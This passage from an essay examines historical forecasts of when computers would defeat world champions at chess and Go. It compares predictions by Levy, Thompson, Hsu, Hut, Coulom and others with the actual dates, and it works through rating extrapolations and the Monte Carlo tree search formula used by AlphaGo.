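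The programs of the time gave the AI researchers little reason for such confidence. A few weeks before the party, Levy had easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, strong players laughed at chess programs in 1970, and some people thought that good play needed intuition and that nobody could program it. At the first American computer championship that year, one program made the worst possible move twice in a row.

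Levy had a better grasp of how far the programs had to go, but he then overestimated the distance. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes his 1973 speculation that no program would earn the International Master title before the turn of the century. He said an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979 he was absolutely sure that a computer would become champion.

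Between those two statements, the programs had become dangerous opponents. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played CHESS 4.7 in Toronto in a match scheduled for six games. He planned to make quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program's search to find. He overdid it in the first game and barely escaped with a draw, then won the next two. Feeling safe, he tried a sharp tactical opening in the fourth and lost. He returned to his plan in the fifth and won, which settled the match at 3.5–1.5. That score implies a lead of about 147 points under the Elo formula, though Levy thought the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was.

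McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter. Levy recalled in the Computer History Museum interview that McCarthy did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. McCarthy had misjudged the timing, and he could already see that he had misjudged the method too.

Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years, and he won that bet too by beating Cray Blitz, the world computer chess champion. He then stopped betting and put up part of a $5,000 prize for the first program to beat him. In December 1989, 21 years after the party, Deep Thought beat him 4–0, a score Levy says he had predicted.

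### The poll that Thompson remembered

At a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, Thompson recalled a poll at a world computer chess championship around 1980 that asked participants whether and when a computer would beat the human champion. He said that most of them answered next year or in five years, and that he alone was not wildly optimistic, having answered 2011. He told the story as a warning against optimism about Go.

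Thompson was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and the story makes him look good. A Usenet message from November 1981, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), does support his account of his own forecast. It reports that he expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years, so between 2006 and 2011. The message gives less support to his account of what everyone else expected. Its writer expected to wait 25 to 40 years, longer than Thompson did, though the writer may not have been at the championship.

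If Thompson remembered the poll correctly, his colleagues' forecasts were 12 to 16 years too early and his was 14 years too late. Although he told the story as the one man in the room who had got it right, his error was about the same size as theirs.

His reason for caution was that brute force might have hit "a brick wall", a view mclure attributes to Thompson. A month later jim (1981), who wrote the chess program TECH, estimated in *Limitations of brute-force programs* that 13 plies was about the most his program could ever search. That would take some 400,000 processors in parallel, and with many more the speed of light would become a problem. He mentions Thompson's figure of 11 plies as similar. A 1998 chart by Hans Moravec, which Regan describes, puts Deep Blue at 13 plies, so even if the limit was real, it still allowed the depth the machine needed.

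### What a ply is worth

Thompson measured the value of search depth by making Belle play against a copy of itself that searched deeper, then using the Elo formula to convert the deeper copy's share of the points into a rating difference. At single-digit depths, he found a steady gain of about 200 points per ply. When he and Joe Condon repeated the experiment, the gains began to shrink beyond 7 plies, according to Regan.

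Self-play probably exaggerates how much depth helps against people. The deeper copy searches nearly everything that its opponent searches and a little more, so it can readily punish that opponent's mistakes. A grandmaster overlooks different things. But for a while, games against people showed a similar gain. Hsu and colleagues write that in the 1970s programmers found ratings rising almost in a straight line with search depth, also by about 200 points a ply.

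To turn this into a date, we also need the price of a ply, which in chess is about six times the work. If speed doubles every d years, programs gain a ply every d × log2(6) years. With g points per ply, a program rated R0 in year Y0 therefore reaches a rating of R in the year

Y = Y0 + ((R − R0) / g) × d × log2(6).

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Belle had a United States Chess Federation rating of 2250 in 1983. This estimate uses 2800 as the champion's level, since Kasparov was the first player to pass it. The gap is 550 points, or 2.75 plies at 200 points each. If speed doubles every two years, each extra ply takes 5.2 years, so closing the gap takes 14.2 years and the machine reaches the champion's level in 1997.

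The method appears to do so well here mostly because its inputs were chosen after the event. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Year the program reaches 2800 |
|---|---|
| None | 1997 |
| A ply adds 150 points | 2002 |
| A ply adds 100 points | 2011 |
| Speed doubles every 18 months | 1994 |
| Speed doubles every three years | 2004 |
| A ply costs 13 times the work, as with randomly ordered moves | 2003 |
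| Belle starts from 2100 | 2001 |

Each of these changes is plausible. Condon and Thompson had found that later plies were worth less, and halving the gain alone gives Thompson's date of 2011. The change to Belle's starting point corrects a flaw in the example, which subtracts an American rating from an international one. Levy said in his Computer History Museum interview that American ratings were about 150 points higher. In 1983 nobody knew that Kasparov would raise the rating record above 2800.

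Hardware improved much faster than the example assumes. In 1983 Cray Blitz searched 40,000 to 50,000 positions a second, according to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). Deep Blue searched 200 million, about 4,400 times as many, so the speed of the top machines had doubled roughly every 14 months. That increase is enough to search 4.7 plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, a program rated 2250 in 1983 would have reached almost 3200 by 1997. Deep Blue's result against Kasparov suggests a rating of about 2850, though six games give only a rough estimate. In practice, each ply seems to have added about 130 points, or 160 if we first convert Belle's rating to the international scale. The example gets the right year because it underestimates hardware growth and overestimates the gain per ply, and the two errors roughly cancel.

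If returns keep shrinking, the machine may never reach the champion's level. Uski, another Usenet discussion, contains a table that starts at 2200 points for a program searching 1,000 positions a second. The first doubling of speed adds 70 points, and each later one adds about nine tenths as much as the one before. These numbers were chosen because they looked reasonable. The total gain can't exceed 70 / (1 − 0.9) = 700 points, so no amount of speed would take this program past 2900, and it would never catch a champion rated 2950. At Deep Blue's speed, the same pattern gives about 2790, practically level with Kasparov.

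This makes the divided panel of 1984 look less foolish. Belle and Cray Blitz had reached master strength by then, and programs were clearly improving. But experts could look at the same ratings and disagree about whether the gains were steady or slowing, and those who thought they were slowing could doubt that a machine would ever win. Nobody could have settled that disagreement without building faster machines.

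### Levy's article and the Edmonton poll

By 1984, Levy was optimistic again. In that year's November issue of Creative Computing, he predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by the magazine's twentieth anniversary, about ten years away. A program did so four years later.

Levy then published *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986) in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. Thirty years later, in *The Games Computers Play* for HuffPost UK, he wrote that the article had named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion. If it did, it was one of the best technology forecasts on record.

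The earlier evidence does not support Levy's memory of having predicted 1997. In the 1993 thread, Jay Whitley summarised a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn. According to Whitley, in 1986 Levy plotted the performance of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached champion level in 1994. The article may also have given a later, more cautious date for a match, but in 1989 Levy expected the event in 2014, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in 1997. His memory is probably a case of the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described. Even so, extending the trend in past ratings gave Levy an excellent forecast, only three years too early.

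The figure of 2014 comes from the best survey of the period, which the same book reports. At the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players were asked when a program would defeat the human champion. According to Phelps and Whitley, the mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005, and the median appears to have been about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, said 1994, Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, said 2000, and David Cahlander said never.

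The group's median date was three years too late, which is good for a group forecast made eight years ahead. If we treat it as a single forecaster's median and assume a constant yearly chance of a machine win, the probability of a win by 1997 is 40%, a surprisal of 1.3 bits. The mean was less accurate because a few distant dates pull it up, and it leaves out the people who said never.

When Whitley asked in the thread whether he wanted to change his answer, Hyatt said he now suspected that it might happen between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years puzzling over isolated passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns ahead to stop them and no friendly pawns beside them for support. Such a pawn can win the game or be lost. A person can usually tell which will happen, but the outcome may depend on manoeuvres far too long for a program to search. Hyatt concluded that the programs already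 searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge. He may well have been right about pawns, but his new forecast was 13 to 23 years late, while his old one had missed by three years.

Other contributors guessed 1994, 1996, 2003 and 2008. One correctly expected a computer to beat the champion in a single game in 1996, when Kasparov lost the opening game in Philadelphia that February. The same contributor expected a match victory in 2020, which was 23 years too late. Another said no match would ever happen, because no champion would agree to play once the machines were obviously improving. Steven Edwards had won $50 by betting that a program would pass 2400 before the end of 1990. He had staked it, double or nothing, on one reaching world champion status by the end of 1995, which was about sixteen months too early.

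### Deep Thought and Deep Blue

In 1985 Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, began to design a single chip that could generate chess moves. He modeled it on Belle, but it was small and cheap enough for students to build machines around it. Deep Thought, the second of these machines, searched 750,000 positions a second.

Besides being fast, the machine searched a line of play more deeply when it found only one good reply, so it could follow a long forced sequence to the end. It also adjusted about 120 numbers in its evaluation function by comparing the moves it rated highest with those played in 900 master games. In November 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in California.

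In January of that year a reporter had asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way", according to Hsu and colleagues. A computer did so within ten months. But Kasparov himself easily won both games of an exhibition against an experimental version of Deep Thought in October 1989. A few days later, at Harvard, an IBM representative announced a machine that would examine a billion moves a second. Kasparov said that computers were not yet a threat to the champion and that he would find a way to deal with them when they were, according to posts of the time collected by Chess for All Ages (2015).

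In 1990 Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, extended their curve relating speed to playing strength to a new machine that would search a billion positions a second. This was more than 1,000 times Deep Thought's speed and would allow searches of 14 or 15 plies. They calculated that if the old relation between speed and strength held, the machine would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record on the scale they used. With some other improvements, it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted it would take four years.

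In the same year Hans Berliner, whose machine Hitech was the first to pass a 2400 rating, published self-play experiments with three colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion. They warned that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains from searching deeper. Deeper search without more chess knowledge, they wrote, would not lead to world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Murray Campbell co-wrote both articles, so the disagreement was not only between rival laboratories.

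Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections, and a rough calculation supports this. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned billion, which reduced its search depth by about 0.9 of a ply. Even with that reduction, the 1990 method predicts a rating of about 3220. The 1997 match suggests about 2960 on the same scale, so the builders had overrated their machine by about 260 points. They still won because they had aimed so far above the champion's level. Berliner's team was right that the gains would disappoint, but wrong if it thought this would protect the champion for long. The match didn't refute the team's narrower claim, about greater depth without added knowledge, because IBM's team had improved more than speed.

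Kasparov also made a prediction, in a private message that Hsu and colleagues quote. He conceded that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Seven years later, he lost to a machine that searched at a fifth of that speed.

### Who was surprised, and about what

The table sets the dated forecasts of a computer beating the world champion against 1997.

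| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| about 1980 | Most participants in the poll, as Thompson recalled | 1981 to 1985 | 12 to 16 years early |
| about 1980 | Thompson | 2011 | 14 years late |
| 1986 | Levy's extended line | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Median of the Edmonton poll | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Hsu | 1994 | 3 years early |
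| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1990 | Adams | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The errors shrink over time, but this makes the later optimists look better than they should, because a forecast made in 1990 could be at most seven years too early but could be too late by any amount. It is fairer to compare forecasts made at about the same time, and by that test the trend line did well. Levy's trend line of 1986 was 14 years closer to the correct date than his judgement of 1989. Hyatt's first answer was more accurate than the one he gave after studying the difficulties. Close study of a hard problem seems to have made both men forget that the programs had been improving for years without solving problems of that kind. Two cases don't prove much, though, and the builders, who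 trusted the trend line most, expected too much of it.

Levy's win in 1978 surprised the AI researchers. McCarthy, Michie and Papert had bet that a program would beat him by then, and Papert would have accepted a deadline half as long. Few chess players can have been surprised by the result. They had more to learn from the fourth game, in which a program beat Levy, an International Master, after he chose to fight it on tactics.

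In 1988 and 1989, machines surprised strong players by succeeding sooner than they had expected. These players had thought themselves safe for years to come, and Kasparov's "No way" is the clearest record of that confidence. People who followed the ratings had less reason to be surprised, and Levy had expected such a win by about 1994. According to the Computer History Museum, the world championship began to seem within reach when Hitech and Deep Thought defeated two respected grandmasters. Kasparov's easy win over Deep Thought in October 1989 surprised nobody, including the machine's builders, though they found its play disappointing.

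By 1997, few specialists can have been surprised that a computer would eventually win. Among the Edmonton answers that Whitley listed, only Cahlander's was "never". The date was mildly surprising, since some had expected the win later and others earlier. Under the constant-chance formula, Levy's predicted date of 2014 gives a surprisal of 2.3 bits, and Hyatt's revised answer, taken as 2015, gives 3.1 bits. Hsu had expected the win in 1994.

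The machine won mostly through speed, which was more surprising than the date of its win, but for most people the surprise had worn off long before the match. McCarthy had conceded the point in 1978. The Usenet writer of 1981 still expected a champion to use tens or hundreds of thousands of stored chess patterns to narrow its search, and Hyatt was waiting for better knowledge in 1993. A win mostly through speed should have surprised them both, even if it came when they expected.

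How late the pessimists were also depends on what counts as defeating the champion. Whitley took the Edmonton question to mean that the computer would be demonstrably superior, which a single match won by one point did not show. Chabris (1997), a chess editor writing days after the match, ranked Deep Blue among the greatest players of all time. Levy (1997) was more careful and placed it in the world's top four, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. In 2002 and 2003 leading programs played three matches against Vladimir Kramnik and Kasparov, all of which Regan lists as drawn. Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. If machines first became clearly better in that year, the Edmonton mean of 2005 was one year early, Thompson was five years late and Hsu was twelve years early.

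## Go: why forecasts ranged from a few years to a century

Early Go programs had no ratings to extrapolate from, because they did not play in human tournaments. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes this point from David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s. People therefore based their forecasts on how hard the game felt, and some guessed it would take a century. Better measurements became available in the late 2000s, and a few forecasters who used them came within about a year of the right date. Other well-informed people were still off by eight years or more.

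### The first expectations

The earliest expert opinion, in Good's *The Mystery of Go* (1965), gave no date. Good predicted only that a reasonable game of Go would be harder to program than a reasonable game of chess. He wrote that an experienced player often can't explain convincingly to a beginner why one move is better than another. The player might say that the move looks influential, or combines attack and defence, and that the alternative seems too timid or too close to the enemy. A computer could use these judgments if somebody could express them as exact quantities, Good wrote, "but hardly any progress has been made in this direction".

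Good was right that machines would master chess before Go, and his reason held for the next forty years. He also gave a rough idea of how much a program had to improve by counting some thirty grades of Go player, each a 2 to 1 favourite against the grade below. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a lead of 120 Elo points, so the bottom and top grades are about 3,500 points apart.

Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program in 1968, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. The program estimated who controlled which territory using an influence function, in which stones affect the points around them. Grace concludes that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and took another thirty years to pass the best players.

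### The Ing prize

Under Go's handicap system, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game starts. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap in strength between the two players.

The Ing foundation in Taiwan based a series of prizes on this system. Each year the best program in its computer tournament could play three local youth champions, who were typically about 12 years old and strong amateurs, ranked 5 or 6 dan. Whenever a program won a prize, the next prize required a smaller handicap. The table gives a selection of the prizes, which Fotland's website, Smart Games, lists in New Taiwan dollars.

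| Handicap | Prize (NT$) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 moves | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 14 moves | 150,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 12 moves | 200,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 10 moves | 250,000 | Handtalk, 1997 |
| 8 moves | 400,000 | nobody |
| None, against a top professional | 40,000,000 | nobody |

The foundation offered its top prize, worth about US$1.6 million, only through 2000. In 1997, The New York Times called the prize perhaps "an impossible dream" and joked that Go programmers hoped for an extension of another century or two.

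Forecasters could have extrapolated from the prizes that programs won, but few people seem to have noticed the trend. The handicap fell from 16 stones to 10 in six years, or one stone a year. At that rate a program would have played the youth champions on even terms in 2007. The best professionals were perhaps five stones stronger, which puts a win against them in about 2012, only four years too early. This would have been a bold forecast in 1997, and it would have looked wrong for the next few years, because no program won another of these prizes before the contest ended in 2001.

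Programs looked far weaker in other games from the period. In August 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 6 dan who had written a Go program himself, gave The Many Faces of Go a handicap of 29 stones and won by six points. Müller (2001), in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, explains that most of the program's moves were quite reasonable, but it kept trying to fight a stronger opponent on equal terms when it should have protected its enormous lead. A few weeks earlier the professional Janice Kim had beaten Handtalk after giving it a similar handicap, although Handtalk had beaten the youth champions the year before after receiving only ten stones.

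A 1998 program therefore needed ten stones or thirty depending on whether its opponent knew how to exploit it. A spectator at one of the 29-stone games could easily have concluded that the problem would not be solved in the lifetime of anyone present.

### Piet Hut's hundred years

The best-known forecast about Go appeared in The New York Times in July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, said "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it might take even longer. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and, within a few months, beat every existing program.

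That was a fair description of 1997, but it doesn't cover how fast programs were improving. None of the computer scientists quoted in the article gave a date. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go", but that was a claim about method. His own program used about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, to narrow some 200 legal moves down to five or ten. This was Good's idea of writing down the principles, and after thirty years it had produced a program that a novice could soon overtake.

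Later retellings gave the guess by Hut, an astrophysicist, more authority than he had claimed for it. *Notch one more for computers* quotes a passage that attributes the hundred-year figure to the newspaper and doesn't mention Hut. Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* named him in January 2016, but treated his guess as a schedule by saying the moment had come "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". Even by Hut's date, a victory in the 2010s would have been only about eighty years early.

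After Lee Sedol's defeat, the reporter who had interviewed Hut contacted him again for an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied, and he called the result stunning. The reporter described the old forecast as "the prevailing wisdom". Pessimism probably did prevail in 1997, but the reporter's earlier article doesn't show that experts shared Hut's estimate of a century.

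### Two lists of games

Specialists in game programs had already made a more careful forecast. Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg published "Which Games Will Survive?" in 1991, with predictions of how well programs would play in the year 2000. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed the field a decade later and looked ahead to 2010. Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013), in *Games solved*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces both lists. (He is not the Feng-hsiung Hsu who built Deep Blue.)

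The forecasters sorted games into five levels. A game is "solved" when its result under perfect play is known. "Over champion" means clearly better than the best person, "world champion" means equal to the best person, and "grand master" means able to beat most people. "Amateur" is the lowest level. The table compares some of their forecasts with what happened.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Forecast for 2010 | Outcome |
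|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | world champion | over champion | beat the champion in 1997 |
| Checkers | over champion | solved | solved in 2007 |
| Othello | over champion | solved | beat the champion 6–0 in 1997, but full board unsolved in 2010 |
| Awari | solved | solved | solved in 2002 |
| Go, 9 by 9 board | grand master | world champion | near the best professionals by the early 2010s |
| Go, full board | amateur | amateur | amateur 1 dan in 2010 |

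The forecasts have a good record. They put chess at the champion's level ten years in advance, and their errors were small except for Othello. They were also right both times about Go on the full board.

They could hardly have been wrong about it, though. "Amateur" covers everyone from a child who has just learned the rules to Müller, so a program could improve enormously and still be an amateur. The second list implies that no machine would match the champion by 2010, but it gives no date for a victory and fits one in 2100 as well as one in 2016.

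Other specialists at the time saw no clear way forward. Bouzy and Cazenave, two French Go programmers, wrote in their survey that standard AI methods helped Go programs but did not make them strong, and that Go required new methods. The review *Computer Go 1984–2000* reported that the playing strength of Go programs "lags far behind most other games".

Fotland believed that a strong Go program would teach programmers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would. The chess publisher ChessBase disagreed in *Forget chess*. It thought "a number-crunching brute force solution" was far more likely to come first, as it had in chess.

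### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Programmers got the new method they needed in 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom combined a search tree with random sampling in his program Crazy Stone. He called this Monte Carlo tree search. It judges moves by sampling many continuations and explores the promising moves further. The program repeats this process thousands of times for each move.

1. It starts at the present position and walks down the tree it has built so far, choosing at each position the move with the highest score on a formula given below.
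2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. From there it plays the game to the end with random or nearly random moves for both sides.
4. It records who won at every position it passed through on the way down.

When time runs out, it usually plays the move that it has sampled most often.

The formula has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its time on moves that have done well, but a good move may have lost its first few sampled games by bad luck. A common solution gives each move the score

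w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of sampled games that began with the move, w is how many of them the player to move won, N is the total number of sampled games from the position, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus for neglected moves, and it shrinks as the program samples the move more.

Suppose that a program has sampled 100 games from a position with three possible moves, and that c is 1.

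| Move | Games | Wins | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten games are too few to dismiss it. If C then loses four games in a row, its score drops to 0.86 and the program turns to B. Over thousands of games, the program spends most of its effort on the best move, and the tree grows deepest where the play is promising.

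This gets round the missing evaluation function because the program can score a finished game by counting. Random play is poor Go, but if Black wins 60% of random games after one move and 50% after another, that is some evidence that the first move is better. The tree gradually replaces the random play near its root with better play. Good had expected a program either to contain the principles of strategy or to learn them. The new programs did well with very little built-in or learned strategy. According to IEEE Spectrum (2014), one program that played at grandmaster level "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules".

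Go programs improved quickly with the new method. Only a few years earlier, according to Communications of the ACM, they could not compete well even with amateurs. They now came close to the best professionals on the 9 by 9 board and could give experienced players a decent game on the full board.

### One stone a year

Amateur Go ranks count down from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Neighbouring ranks are roughly one handicap stone apart. Professionals have a separate dan scale, up to 9, with much smaller gaps between ranks.

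Tsan-sheng Hsu rates the best programs at between 4 and 1 kyu in 2008, 1 dan in 2010 and 3 dan in 2011. In June 2012 the program Zen held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, a server where people and programs play online. These ranks imply faster progress than the average of about one stone a year over several decades, but they come from different rating systems and may be off by a stone or two.

To turn a rate into a date, divide the remaining gap by the yearly gain:

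Y = Y0 + H / s,

where Y0 is the starting year, H is the number of stones that separate the program from the best players, and s is the number of stones it gains each year. Zen's rank of 5 dan left it less than five stones behind. With H at 5 and s at 1, it would catch up in 2017. An error of two stones either way moves the date to 2015 or 2019.

Games against professionals give a second estimate. In 2008 a program beat a professional 8 dan with a handicap of eight stones, and another professional beat a program that had seven. In March 2012 Zen beat a professional 9 dan twice, first with five stones and then with four. The handicap needed to win had fallen by four stones in four years, again one a year, and at that rate programs would need no handicap by 2016, the year AlphaGo played Lee in March.

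Once we know the outcome, it is easy to find a trend line that fits it. A line through the earlier Ing prizes gives 2012, but it would have looked hopeless by 2005. Rank is also a crude measure of progress. If professionals are close in strength because they are near the limit of human play, the last stones of improvement may be the hardest to gain.

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best people in four years. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee five months later, so Yamashita was about a year early at most. His forecast is as good as any of the trend forecasts for chess, but it is much less well known than Hut's.

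### The show of hands in 2012

Taken at face value, the most embarrassing forecast in the record is the one Ken Thompson made at the Turing centenary in June 2012. The Association for Computing Machinery had invited many distinguished computer scientists, and 33 winners of its Turing Award, the field's highest honour, were due to attend. After Thompson told his story about the chess poll, the moderator of his panel asked him whether computers would master Go, and he said he would predict a date "way, way out".

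The moderator then polled the audience. He said he would count down from 100 years in steps of ten, and people raised their hands at the number they favoured. He estimated that about 4% had a hand up at 90 years. More hands rose later, including a fair number at ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, one man raised his hand, and the room laughed. The man explained that computers were getting better at things like reading facial expressions, so Go would not remain a purely logical problem. AlphaGo beat Lee less than four years later.

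Thirty-three Turing Award winners were due to attend the event, but nobody recorded which of them were in the room or how they voted, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that none of them saw it coming. Many people in the audience apparently never raised a hand. They may have thought the answer was "never", or they may not have wanted to guess in public.

The question was also ambiguous, because "ten years" can mean "about ten years from now" or "within ten years". The audience's reactions to hands that went up at 50 suggest that some people understood it in the first sense and some in the second. Anyone who raised a hand at ten and meant "within ten years" was right. Those people had already answered by the time the moderator asked about less than ten, and they may have taken the new question to mean something much sooner.

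Counting down from 100 years probably also raised the estimates. Someone with only a vague idea of the date would hear 100, 90 and 80 first, and might settle on a number before the count reached the shorter forecasts. Thompson had also just warned everyone against optimism, so some people may have avoided short forecasts for fear of being laughed at by people they admired.

Even with all these allowances, the audience was too pessimistic, but it consisted of eminent computer scientists, most of whom had probably never looked at a Go program's rank. Zen had beaten a 9 dan professional with a four-stone handicap three months earlier, and anyone who knew that and the earlier results could have worked out a date within about ten years. The show of hands is therefore weak evidence of what Go programmers expected, though it is good evidence that fame in computing does not make someone an expert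 on Go programs.

### Two experts who said ten years

Feng-hsiung Hsu (2007), in *Cracking Go*, argued that machines would beat the best Go players the way they had beaten the best chess players. He recalled that early chess programmers had wanted machines to examine only the lines that made sense to a human player, an approach that "never really made progress". A Slashdot post by prostoalex, also titled *Cracking Go*, quotes Hsu's "gut feeling" that a machine searching a trillion positions a second would be enough to play at the very highest level.

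A trillion positions per second is 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed. With perfect pruning and 250 moves per position, such a machine could search nearly 11 plies ahead in three minutes. With the same assumption of perfect pruning, Deep Blue could search 12 plies ahead at chess in that time. Hsu may have wanted the machine to search about as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue had in chess. It would still have needed a good evaluation function.

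According to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that excerpts a Wired article and shares its title with Good's essay, Hsu expected success in roughly ten years, or about 2017, one year after the Seoul match. But he also wrote that Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role" in a machine that could beat the best players, and AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. His nearly correct date may owe something to luck, since no machine of the kind he described achieved the win.

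Coulom made the opposite mistake. He had invented the search method that AlphaGo would use, and in 2014, after another match between Crazy Stone and a professional, the Wired reporter asked him when a program would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even this might be too optimistic. He wrote that almost all programmers agreed computers would win eventually, but many Go players were not so sure. The director of a documentary about the game called it an open question whether computers would ever win, and said that people who knew how strong professionals were had their doubts.

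Coulom had reason to be cautious because progress had slowed. Programs still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals in 2014, as they had in 2012. Measured from 2008 to 2014, the gain drops to two thirds of a stone a year, and at that rate the remaining four stones would take until 2020. He could reach 2024 just by assuming that the last stones would be harder to gain, which was reasonable.

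A reader named Alex Lamb asked under the same blog post whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning for Go. Somebody replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". Lamb explained that he meant a specific algorithm that had worked on other games, but he did not expect it to match the best programs of the day. Two years later, a program using more or less the same combination beat Lee.

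### What AlphaGo added

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until its outputs match the examples. In *AI and Play, Part 2*, a history for the Computer History Museum, Hansen Hsu (2020) dates the turning point for large networks to 2012, the year of the show of hands, when one won an image-recognition contest. Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1960s, but these needed much more data and computing power than anyone then had.

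Researchers were working on deep networks for Go by December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. AlphaGo combined two such networks with Monte Carlo tree search, each improving a different step of the search. The policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from records of human games, then improved as the program played against itself. The value network learned to judge positions.

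The policy network changes which moves the program examines. The old formula gives every neglected move a bonus, however silly the move looks. AlphaGo's version multiplies the bonus by P, the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. In simplified form the score is

w/n + c P √N / (1 + n).

Suppose the network gives the moves in the earlier example probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With c still at 1, A now scores 0.70, B 0.60 and C 0.49. The program returns to A, whereas under the old formula it would have tried C for at least four more games. In a real position with 200 moves, the new formula avoids a very large number of such games.

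Earlier programs judged the positions they reached by the results of nearly random games, whereas AlphaGo combined such results with an estimate from its value network. AlphaGo therefore acquired its evaluation function by learning, the second of the routes that Good had described in 1965.

AlphaGo's success with learning surprised those who had backed brute force or handwritten knowledge, but a researcher of the 1970s who had read Good would have had no reason to be astonished. Most parts of the method were old. Hansen Hsu points out that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had learned from self-play at IBM in 1992. Fotland was closer to the right method than ChessBase, since AlphaGo did learn something like a player's sense of which moves matter, but he had tried to write that sense into his program by hand.

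### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

When Google announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, many people said the result had come years earlier than expected. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match, told Scientific American in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that people had expected professional level to take "another 10 years or so". He had expected Fan to win. Jon Diamond, the association's president, told Smithsonian magazine that he had not expected the result for another five to ten years. Both men were recalling earlier expectations, but their accounts deserve some credit because they admit to being surprised.

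Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed that the victory was sudden. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and he and others had said before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic. In 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also cited a gathering of game specialists about a year earlier, where they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. He thought people who called the result a decade early were relying on a few selected quotations.

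He has a good point about the quotations, but his counterexamples are also selected, and most of them also became widely known only after the result. Yamashita's projection is better evidence because it is a dated number derived by a method.

The size of the jump depends on how it is measured. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, according to Smithsonian magazine. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 1,080 points, or nine of Good's grades. At one grade a year, a gain of that size would take nine years.

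The gain looks smaller in games against people. Programs needed a four-stone handicap against professionals in the spring of 2014, and AlphaGo needed none by March 2016, so the field made four years of normal progress in two. Games between programs probably exaggerate differences in strength, as they did in Thompson's chess experiments with Belle, so games against people are the better guide to when a machine would beat a champion.

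Whether AlphaGo came early also depends on where the extrapolation starts. It arrived on time if the line starts in 2012, but if the line starts at the 2014 stall, it was two years early at one stone a year and four years early at the slower rate. Grace prefers to date superhuman play to 2017, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May of that year. By that definition, the extrapolation from Zen's rank in 2012 was exactly right.

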